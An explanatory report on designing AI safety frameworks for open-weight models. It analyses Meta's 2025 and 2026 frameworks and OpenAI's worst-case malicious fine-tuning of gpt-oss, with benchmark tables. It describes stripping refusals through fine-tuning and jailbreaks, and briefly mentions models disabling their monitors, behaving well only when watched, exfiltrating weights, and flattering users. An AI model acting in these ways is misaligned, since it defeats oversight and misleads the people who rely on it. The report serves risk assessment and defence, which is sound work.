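# Designing safety frameworks for model weights that cannot be withdrawn

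## What changes when weights are public

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written policy on when a model is too dangerous to train further or release, and what the developer must do before going ahead. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many of the precautions assume that the developer keeps the model on computers it controls, where it can monitor how people use the model, fix faults as they appear and shut the model down if necessary.

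Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the assumption that a developer keeps control of its model fails. Once the files are on other people's machines, the developer has little say over them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If the gap stays that small, a capability that triggers a framework's precautions in a closed model will probably appear in an open-weight one within a year, and the developer of that model will not be able to reverse a decision to release it.

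### What weights are and what a download allows

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. When someone types a question, the computer turns it into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations to produce the answer. Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples until the answers are good. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. The trained weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

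Most people use a model without holding its files, through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model on the developer's machines and receive only its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all public. Many models called "open source" fall in between, because the developer publishes the weights but not the data or training code. Withholding these matters less for safety than for scientists who want to reproduce the model, since the weights are enough to run and change it.

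Safety frameworks have the most trouble with people changing the model. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, described the usual methods in its 2024 report on open weights. The most common is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. People can also store the weights at lower precision, remove some of them, or merge several models into one, without needing new data. All of these methods take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

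Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but running a very large one still takes specialised hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at the frontier the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. It adds, however, that one professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the altered copy, which people without that skill can then download.

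### How a framework works for a hosted model

Developers usually evaluate a model, compare the result with a threshold, apply safeguards, release the model, then monitor it and correct problems. The core of this sequence is an if-then commitment, in which the developer commits to a given action if tests show a given dangerous capability. For example, the version of OpenAI's policy in METR's comparison has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give people with only basic training meaningful help towards making a known threat, beyond the help available from 2021 tools. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

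For a hosted model, a large share of those safeguards operate after launch. Google DeepMind's list includes monitoring, account moderation, user verification, and finding and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required the company to show that it would detect and fix any jailbreak quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic has since replaced that version, according to METR's index *Published company policies*, but its reasoning is typical in that the developer expects some attacks to succeed and relies on responding quickly.

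Safety frameworks have weaknesses even for hosted models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading American developers had published fuller policies, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. However, the developer can still act on a hosted model if a judgement proves wrong.

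Some companies state that their safeguards depend on keeping control of the weights. Magic, which builds coding models, writes in its policy that its safeguards are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". Eleven of the twelve companies describe measures to prevent theft of the weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the control these measures protect, so it cannot adopt the rest of the framework unchanged.

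### What becomes of each lever

A developer can offer a model through its API before publishing the weights. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did roughly this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists phased access, starting with registered API users, among its safety mitigations, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Suppose a company serves a new model through its API for three months and then publishes the weights. In the second month, it discovers that some customers have found prompts that get the model to help them break into computer networks.

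The company discovers this because it can see the traffic. Its other controls depend on usage monitoring, which ends when the weights are downloaded, because a copy on someone else's server sends the company no logs. From the fourth month on, the company has only indirect signs, such as altered versions that people post in public, incident reports, or patterns of abuse on similar hosted systems.

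During the API period the company can also tighten its filters, the separate programs that check each request and each answer. It can ship the same filters with the weights, but anyone running a private copy can leave them off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still considers them worthwhile, because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and save honest businesses from having to build their own. The company's refusal training, by contrast, is part of the weights and so comes with every copy, though further training may weaken it.

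A company that hosts a model can close intruders' accounts and ask new customers to prove who they are. People who download public weights don't need an account with the company, so it cannot choose who uses the model. The nearest substitute is a licence that forbids certain uses. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the example of Meta, whose licence terms prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly still used for Chinese military purposes.

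Publishing a model's weights makes its flaws harder to patch. If people are exploiting a flaw in a model available only through an API, the company can retrain the model to resist the exploit and replace the old version, and every customer gets the repaired model at their next request. Once the weights are public, the company can still retrain the model and post new weights, but nobody has to install them. Businesses that built products on the old weights keep the flaw until they update, and the people exploiting it have a strong incentive to keep using the old copy.

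Hosted models are vulnerable to misuse. Attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, which customers have used to override safety training. But a company that serves its model through an API has a chance to detect misuse and respond, and publishing the weights removes most of that chance.

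### A decision in one direction

Finally, a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August 2025, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If that model had shown a comparable fault, OpenAI could not have recalled it.

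A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can upload it elsewhere. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central copy to remove. NTIA saw slightly more scope for legal takedown requests with large or heavily used models, because people tend to run those in commercial data centres.

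A developer can therefore publish a model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them, so wrongly delaying publication and wrongly publishing have unequal consequences. If the company in the example waits another three months and its worry proves groundless, it has delayed the benefits by three months. If it publishes and the worry proves right, the harm continues for as long as people find the model worth using. The damage from a fault in a hosted model is roughly the rate of misuse multiplied by the time the developer takes to notice and fix the fault. After publication, the developer no longer controls how long the misuse lasts. At best, it can try to make the model obsolete sooner by offering a safer and better model, as the UK AI Security Institute suggests.

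Even so, waiting may not always be the right choice. Delay has its own drawbacks, and one more release may add little risk where equally capable weights are already public.

### What a framework has to do instead

If nobody can correct a release, the company has to apply its framework beforehand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that irreversibility makes every action before release more important. The three months of API service help, though less than one might expect. They give the company evidence about how people use the model when its safeguards are on and their use is observed, but hardly any about what people will do with altered copies in private, so the company has to look for that evidence itself.

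A developer that releases a model's weights has to test altered versions of the model as well as the one it ships. Ordinary tests, which grade a model's answers to questions, give only a lower limit on what an attacker could get out of the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore includes malicious fine-tuning in any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model, and the UK AI Security Institute calls such testing a crucial step before release. Users who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes can also weaken its safeguards without noticing, as Özcan and colleagues point out.

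The company also has to re-estimate residual risk, which is the risk left after the safeguards it counts. Its estimate for the API included filters, account bans and monitoring. For the downloadable weights, it can count only safeguards that withstand a user's attempts to remove them. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If so, the useful measure of a safeguard is how much effort an attacker needs to remove it.

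If the altered model is over the threshold and no lasting safeguard brings it back under, the company could still offer it through the API with added controls. For a downloadable model, the main control left is to withhold the weights, though the company might continue to sell access or publish only part of them. British and American official bodies have recognised that restricting open release is among the strongest safeguards available, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds no clear mechanism for acting on this. A framework for open weights has to supply one by naming the test result that stops publication and the person with the authority to stop it.

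Casper and colleagues survey how far present techniques can support all this, and set out 16 unsolved technical problems particular to open weights. Several concern prevention, including which harmful material a developer can filter out of the training data without losing useful abilities, and how to train a model so that its safeguards resist tampering. Others concern measurement, since nobody yet knows which combination of attacks gives a fair picture of the worst case, and trying them all would take too many resources. The remaining problems arise around and after release. They include how to give people part of a model without letting them reconstruct the rest, and how to trace the models derived from it when ordinary modifications can erase the identifying marks.

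Developers had reported little on any of it. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the ten most downloaded language-model families of 2025, limited to one per organisation. Six developers mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, some in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing a tampered version of its model, gpt-oss, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged deployment. Companies may have done work they did not report, and the count stops in October 2025, before most of the releases that now matter.

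### What withholding costs

A framework that can lead a developer to withhold a model's weights has to account for what the public would lose. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study a model's internals, which some safety research requires. Casper and colleagues cite independent studies of R1, a near-frontier model, that became possible when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its weights. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines and keep its records there. Security teams can adapt it to defend their own networks, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can fine-tune it for themselves. Open weights also spread the ability to build on advanced AI beyond the few firms that can afford to train it.

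The economic gains are harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies specifically of open-weight models and argued by analogy from open-source software and open science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Casper and colleagues suggest that some more capable models might enable acute misuse if their weights were public, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed.

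## Separate thresholds for training and for release: Meta's frameworks of 2025 and 2026

A framework can set separate thresholds for release and development, so that a company may continue training a model it considers too dangerous to publish. Above the release threshold, the company may not release the model in a given form, or may do so only with safeguards. Above the development threshold, it must restrict or stop further training. Meta, which published the weights of its main models for years, has set out such a split twice, in different terms. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) barred release at one level and required development to stop at another. Fourteen months later, version 2 of the policy, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced both prohibitions with conditions.

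### Three levels in the 2025 version

Meta began by listing the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company. For each outcome, it wrote threat scenarios describing how an attacker might use a model to cause that outcome, then worked out which capabilities the attacker would need from the model. Meta uses tests of those capabilities to place a model at one of three levels.

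A "moderate" model would give no significant uplift towards any threat scenario, and Meta may release it. Uplift means help beyond what people can already get from textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A "high" model gives significant uplift but does not make a scenario possible. Meta does not release it, limits access to a core research team, and tries to reduce the risk to moderate. A model is "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that model, and if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta then stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts.

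Neither prohibition is absolute. Meta may release a model rated high once mitigations have reduced its rating to moderate. When a model reaches critical, Meta pauses development and checks whether any barrier remains between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If one does, Meta adds it to the framework as a further scenario and rates the model again, which can lower the rating to high. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker who has made a pathogen but has no way to spread it has not yet caused a catastrophe. But Meta could also resume work on a critical model by revising the framework without changing the model, at the moment when it would most want a lower rating.

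### When training itself is dangerous

Misuse requires a capable model and someone with access to it who wants to do harm. Training produces only the model. While the weights stay on the company's computers, the people who can use them are mostly employees, whom the company can vet and monitor. Publishing the weights gives everyone access at once. Weights that pose a modest danger inside the company may therefore pose a serious one once published.

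Stopping training in such a case would prevent little harm and have significant drawbacks. The company could no longer study the dangerous capability, develop safeguards against it, or offer the finished model through an API with filters and account checks.

The case for stopping is much stronger where harm can occur without release. One way is theft, because someone who steals the weights can do everything that someone who downloads open weights can do. If the company's security is too weak for the model it already has, training a more capable one would make a theft more harmful, so the company should wait until its security has caught up.

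Harm can also come from the company's own use of the model. Staff may use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, including experiments that help build its successor. In one of Meta's version 2 scenarios, AI speeds up development so much that new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the company can evaluate them. In others, a model disables the systems monitoring it or learns to behave well only where it is monitored. Meta groups all of these under loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain it. It expects cyber, chemical and biological harms to come more often from hostile users of deployed models, whereas loss of control may be about as likely under internal use as under any other deployment.

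Judged by these reasons, the 2025 version's threshold for stopping development, a critical level defined by extreme misuse, was an odd choice. It makes some sense as a guard against theft, because the models most useful to attackers would be the most dangerous if stolen. But version 1.1 had no loss-of-control category, so no threshold would have halted training of a model that was of little use to a terrorist but dangerous inside Meta.

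### What changed in 2026

Version 2, dated 7 April 2026, keeps the three levels and changes both what places a model in them and what Meta does next.

| Level | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. **Stop development.** | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. **Develop with mitigations**, and only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. |
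| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable any threat scenario. **Do not release.** | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. **Deploy with mitigations** that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in version 2) | The model gives no significant uplift. **Release.** | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. **Deploy.** |

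Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", and it does cover more. "Substantially contribute" has replaced "uniquely enable" as the main test. Meta defines the new term as being a material factor in an outcome, so a model can meet the test without being indispensable to the attacker. Loss of control is now a risk category. The critical level also covers danger that arises during development, for example in training or while engineers build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. For chemical and biological risks, Meta mentions theft of the weights, internal use and the model's own autonomy as ways a model could contribute to a scenario before full deployment.

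The required actions, however, are softer. The rule at the high risk level has hardly changed, since version 1.1 already allowed release once mitigations had worked, but the starting point is different. Under "do not release", somebody has to justify lifting a ban, while under "deploy with mitigations" the discussion starts with which mitigations to use. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but for open weights there may be no mitigation that lasts.

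Meta no longer automatically pauses development at the critical level. Its table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but doesn't define those levels. The stricter text below the table requires completed risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta would do well to put the stricter wording in the table, since most people will consult that part.

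Meta also gives a practical reason for having a development threshold. Protecting a model dangerous enough to cross it might require restricting the weights to so few people that active development could not continue.

Meta's loss-of-control category still has no threshold for a model copying its own weights out of the company, or for one acquiring resources or replicating by itself, although such behavior would be one of the clearest reasons to stop training. Meta lists these among "emerging" outcomes that it cannot yet measure well enough.

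### A rating for each form of deployment

In version 2, Meta distinguishes five forms of deployment: use by its own staff, access for vetted outsiders, a trial with a small percentage of product users, a closed release in its products, and an open release of the weights. Meta rates a model before mitigations, then judges the residual risk of the planned deployment. A model can therefore be acceptable for one form of deployment but not another.

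Meta's reports on Muse Spark, its main model family of 2026, follow this pattern. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that mitigations and deployment safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the risk from a variant with stronger reasoning as "moderate or lower" when it runs within Meta AI. By July, the models had become more capable, and Meta could not rule out a high rating before mitigations in the chemical and biological domain or in cybersecurity, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta released the model after judging that several layers of mitigation had reduced the risk in every domain to moderate or lower. These conclusions would not apply to downloaded copies of the same weights, because Meta could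 no longer run the deployment safeguards.

Under Meta's wording of the critical level, a change in the release plan could remove a restriction on training. Suppose a model would uniquely enable an attack. If Meta proposes to publish the weights and no safeguard would survive publication, the model is critical and Meta has to restrict its development. If Meta proposes an API instead, filters and account checks might contain the risk, which would lower the rating to high. Yet a thief could steal the weights under either plan. It would be cleaner to base the development rating on what can happen inside the company and to use the release plan only for decisions about release.

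### The cyber rule worked through

Meta defines the per-deployment rating most concretely in its cybersecurity rule. The tests begin with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system or solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. A simple challenge has one target and few defences, and can be solved in a few steps. Meta measures success by pass@10, the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts.

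If the model scores below 75% in every category of simple challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does not have to run harder tests. If it scores 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high for that deployment, and the deployment waits until the harder tests are finished. (One step of the published rule is garbled, but the steps around it make the meaning clear.)

The 75% line is lower than it sounds. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a challenge on a single attempt, its pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. When all the challenges in a category are equally hard, a model that succeeds on only about 13% of its individual attempts reaches a pass@10 of 75%. A low line is sensible for a first screen meant to identify models that are clearly harmless.

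What the model has to work with depends on the deployment. For internal use, Meta tests the base model. For its own apps and for an API, it adds tools and scaffolding. For open weights, and for an API that lets customers fine-tune the model, it does all of this and then fine-tunes the model as well. Suppose that a company following the rule is considering both an ordinary API and an open release, and gets these invented results:

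| Category of simple challenge | API test: tools and scaffolding | Open-weight test: the same, plus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on websites | 62% | 71% |
| Breaking weak encryption | 55% | 60% |
| Analysing compiled programs | 68% | 79% |
| **Rating** | **Moderate or lower** | **Provisionally high** |

The company can launch the API, but it has to hold back the weights because of the score in one category. If the challenges in that category are equally hard, fine-tuning has raised the model's single-attempt success rate only from about 11% to about 14%. If the company planned to let API customers fine-tune the model, it would have to hold back the API too.

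The company now gives the fine-tuned model more realistic tasks, such as attacking a network of several machines with standard defences, or finding and exploiting a serious flaw in a large, real codebase. Meta's examples of results that would confirm a high rating include completing at least one full attack on a realistic corporate network within ten attempts without setting off an alert, and producing a working proof-of-concept exploit for a critical vulnerability in popular software. If the model falls short, the open release can go ahead. If it succeeds, the company needs safeguards that bring the risk back down even against people who can retrain the model. Without them, it keeps the weights and goes on selling the API.

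Meta says that a high rating should rest on "reliable and consistent success", but its first example requires only one success in ten attempts, which is a much lower standard. It gives the 75% figure only as an example. It gives no figure for large-scale fraud, its third cyber outcome, and intends to set thresholds for it after studying what currently limits scammers.

The number of attempts is also the same for every deployment, although an attacker with the weights can make more. A model that solves a challenge 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts (pass@10), which is well below the threshold, but a more than 99% chance in 100 attempts. A company can limit or notice repeated attempts through its API, whereas computing costs are the only limit on somebody running the weights privately. This matters more in a private search for software flaws than against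 a live network, where each failed attempt may alert the defenders. For open releases, it would make sense to report scores for larger numbers of attempts as well.

### The clauses for open weights

Version 2 accounts for fine-tuning in two places besides the cyber rule. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights or offering a fine-tuning API, it commits to "domain-specific capability training". This means training the model further in a dangerous field to estimate the most it could do there. When Meta tests its safeguards for a closed deployment, it assumes attackers have API access and the best known jailbreaks. For an open release, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through continued training.

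These clauses address the main weakness of applying a hosted-model framework to open weights, and they cover the assessment of both capabilities and safeguards. They do not specify how much training is enough. Meta commits to an "attempt to upper bound" the capabilities and to modelling "competent, incentivized" adversaries, but it sets no minimum budget, amount of data or level of skill. A week of fine-tuning by two engineers and a long campaign by a specialist team could both satisfy the wording yet produce different ratings. Meta's acceptance criterion for biological safeguards also depends partly on how often a model refuses harmful requests, a behaviour that further training can remove.

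Meta also promises to update its preparedness report, the public account of its tests and decisions, "promptly" when a model moves from a closed deployment to an open release, but it does not promise to publish the update before the weights. If the update comes after the weights, outsiders who find a mistake in it can no longer get the release reversed.

Meta made such a move on 15 October 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the existing Muse Spark 1.2. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model had extra safety training because of the open release and met the thresholds required by the company's framework. Meta put detailed results in the model card, a summary that accompanies the weights, and said the full evaluation report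 would be available soon, although downloads had already begun. Meta also released software support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it had every reason to expect modified versions.

Meta calls the policy it applied the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which may be a new title for version 2 or a new set of rules. The announcement is therefore not clear evidence of how well version 2 works.

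### OpenAI's simpler split

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also separates training from release. A model that reaches its High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI assigns these levels by capability. The planned deployment affects which safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI could not move a model from Critical to High by planning to offer it through an API instead of as a download.

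For open weights, the High rule effectively bans publication unless some safeguard works without OpenAI's help. OpenAI did not have to decide whether such a safeguard existed for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that versions of gpt-oss that the company had deliberately trained for biological and cyber tasks still performed below o3, a closed model that had not reached High.

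Meta's approach of rating each deployment separately has the advantage of showing when fine-tuning pushes a model over a threshold. A company that assigns one level per model has to remember to base that level on the fine-tuned version whenever it considers publishing the weights.

### What remains a matter of judgement

With a single threshold, a company would have to either halt research on any model too dangerous to publish or publish any model safe enough to train. Separate thresholds for training and release avoid that choice. They probably also make it easier for evaluators to rate models honestly, because a high risk rating for open release doesn't shut down the whole project.

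Someone still has to decide whether a model "substantially contributes" to a catastrophe. In 2025 Meta wrote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift, and left the decision to experts and senior managers. The numbers in version 2 are mostly useful at the lower end, for identifying models that need no further investigation. For a model near the high threshold, the decision still depends on how realistic the tests were and how evaluators interpret the results.

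Under the security rules in both versions, Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such qualification for models at the high risk level. Meta has therefore left itself room to decide that protection is impractical for the models that most need it.

Version 2 does at least specify who decides. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, can approve a deployment, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta consults outside experts where it considers this appropriate, but none of them has a veto. The company's AI leadership also has a competitive interest in the outcome. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, its AI chief presented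 the model as getting closer to those of the two rival companies. This kind of conflict of interest is common in the industry, but it is more serious when the decision cannot be reversed.

### Keeping a model that cannot be published

Separate thresholds will sometimes leave a company with a finished model that it is not allowed to release. By then it has spent the training budget, and the model loses value every month as competitors catch up. Version 2 also allows the company to add mitigations and retest until the model passes. Some of this is ordinary engineering, but after enough attempts the model may pass by luck or because the company fitted the safeguards to the tests. The company could reduce this risk by setting the tests and pass marks before training ends and by reporting failed attempts along with the successful one.

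It is hard to establish whether commercial pressure has changed a release decision, and Meta's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence. In August the company promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The same month its chief executive, Zuckerberg, argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that concentrating control of AI in a few hands is itself dangerous. Meta may have finished its safety tests before it made the promise, but if it had not, a bad result would have forced it to break a public commitment.

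On the other hand, Constantin noted that Meta would not say in September whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3, and the company kept a more capable model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta gave security and performance as its reasons, which do not establish that the model had failed a release threshold. Meta had also launched Muse Wonder as a closed product, so the model was still in use while its weights were withheld. A developer that depends on open releases and has little hosted business would find it harder to hold a model back.

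Limited access can relieve some of this pressure. For models with dangerous cyber capabilities, Meta says it will consider giving access to defenders, such as major software providers and widely used open-source projects. It sees a similar case for giving trusted scientists controlled access to a model's biological capabilities. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when developers should release models openly. They propose tiers of access in which openness depends on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure.

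A withheld model could be stolen, but that risk is a weak argument for publishing it. If the chance of theft is 5% a year, it is about 10% over two years, whereas publication would make the weights available to everyone with certainty. These probabilities don't capture the whole difference, because a thief is likely to be a capable and hostile group, and the company might never discover the theft. The danger also fades once equally capable models are public, so the company may need to protect the weights for only a limited time. Neither of Meta's tables sets such a period or provides for deleting a model that the company cannot use safely.

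Companies that normally publish their weights have little reason to guard a model they intend to release, but its weights exist before anyone knows its risk rating. Meta maintains baseline security for the frontier models it releases and adds heightened controls only when a model is rated high or critical. If a thief copies the weights before testing is finished, those controls come too late. A developer that plans an open release should therefore protect each model from the start of training as though it might fail the release test.

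## Testing the model an attacker could make: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Meta's 2026 rules require the company to fine-tune a model before an open release but do not specify how much fine-tuning is enough. OpenAI had to decide this for itself in the summer of 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers acted as a well-funded attacker would and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what it could do.

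The model has about 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025, along with a smaller version, under a licence that allows almost any use. The company said it wanted people to be able to control and modify their own AI, and hoped the world would build on free American technology "based on democratic values" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*).

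### The trouble with counting refusals

Developers who published weights before gpt-oss generally estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* cites Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. It says these measurements are useful but describe only the version the developer releases. Someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, or train it directly for harmful work.

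In OpenAI's own tests, the released gpt-oss refused to answer a set of long questions about creating a biological threat, so it scored zero. After the researchers trained away its refusals, it scored 62.5%, compared with about 20% for human experts. The knowledge was already in the released weights, but counting refusals would not have revealed it.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model as a worst-case attacker might, a method they call "malicious fine-tuning", and ran the capability tests from OpenAI's framework on the altered versions.

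### Building the attacker's version

The imagined attacker has technical skill, good software for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI used the same software it uses to train its own reasoning models, so it had better tools than almost any real attacker would.

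The attacker's budget was also generous. OpenAI reports that the original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The attacker could spend a similar amount on modifying the model, although the researchers assumed that this attacker could not have built it from scratch.

In one part of the training, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same. The rest of the training aimed to build dangerous skills, with separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

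For biology, the researchers trained the model to alternate between reasoning and searching the web, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores on similar tests. They added specialist questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments the model had lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they also built a dataset for that skill.

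For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, the same kind of puzzle that Meta uses for its first screen. They gave the model a command line, standard security tools and a web browser, but blocked websites that contained solutions. OpenAI kept all the altered models private and published only an outline of the method.

The researchers compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High level. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that could browse and didn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

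### Biology: strong on knowledge, weak in the laboratory

OpenAI's own biology tests covered four kinds of skill. A multiple-choice test covered tacit knowledge, meaning things that people usually learn only by working in the field. The long questions covered the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA tested the ability to fix errors in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench, a new test, did the same with procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online.

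The scores in the table are percentages. The column for open rivals shows the best score among the three models, none of which had browsing or extra training.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | Best open rival | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
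| Long threat questions | 0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 23.8 (R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 18.4 (R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The human scores were not all calculated the same way. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, while a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scores 42%. The TroubleshootingBench figure is the 80th percentile of 12 experts.

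Removing refusals and adding browsing produced most of the improvement. The specialist biology training then added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. On ProtocolQA, all the changes together raised the score from 26.5% to 28.2%, or about two questions out of 108. This suggests that an attacker with a modest budget could get most of the improvement these methods offer, and that a well-funded attacker would gain little more.

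The fully trained version scored below o3 on all four tests in the table. (It is one point ahead on tacit knowledge in the paper's text, but o3 is ahead in both the paper's chart and the model card.) The results for gpt-oss against the three open-weight models were mixed, and it was clearly better than all of them only on TroubleshootingBench.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of R1 with browsing. The match with o3 is less reassuring than OpenAI's own ProtocolQA result because it leaves no gap between gpt-oss and o3, the closed model used for comparison.

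The researchers also tried having many copies of the model answer a question and taking the most common answer, but this did not help. OpenAI counts gpt-oss's restriction to text as a further limit, since much laboratory work depends on looking at things. An attacker could partly get around this by pairing the model with another one that describes images.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. The researchers found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that an attacker might not gain much by training the model on more biology text.

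### Cybersecurity: little gain from more training

OpenAI tested the cybersecurity version on professional-level challenges that it had kept out of training. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. By that measure, it scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the released gpt-oss was smaller than the margin of error.

The researchers also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack requires a long chain of steps. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a scenario unaided. The paper and the model card differ on whether any model succeeded with hints.

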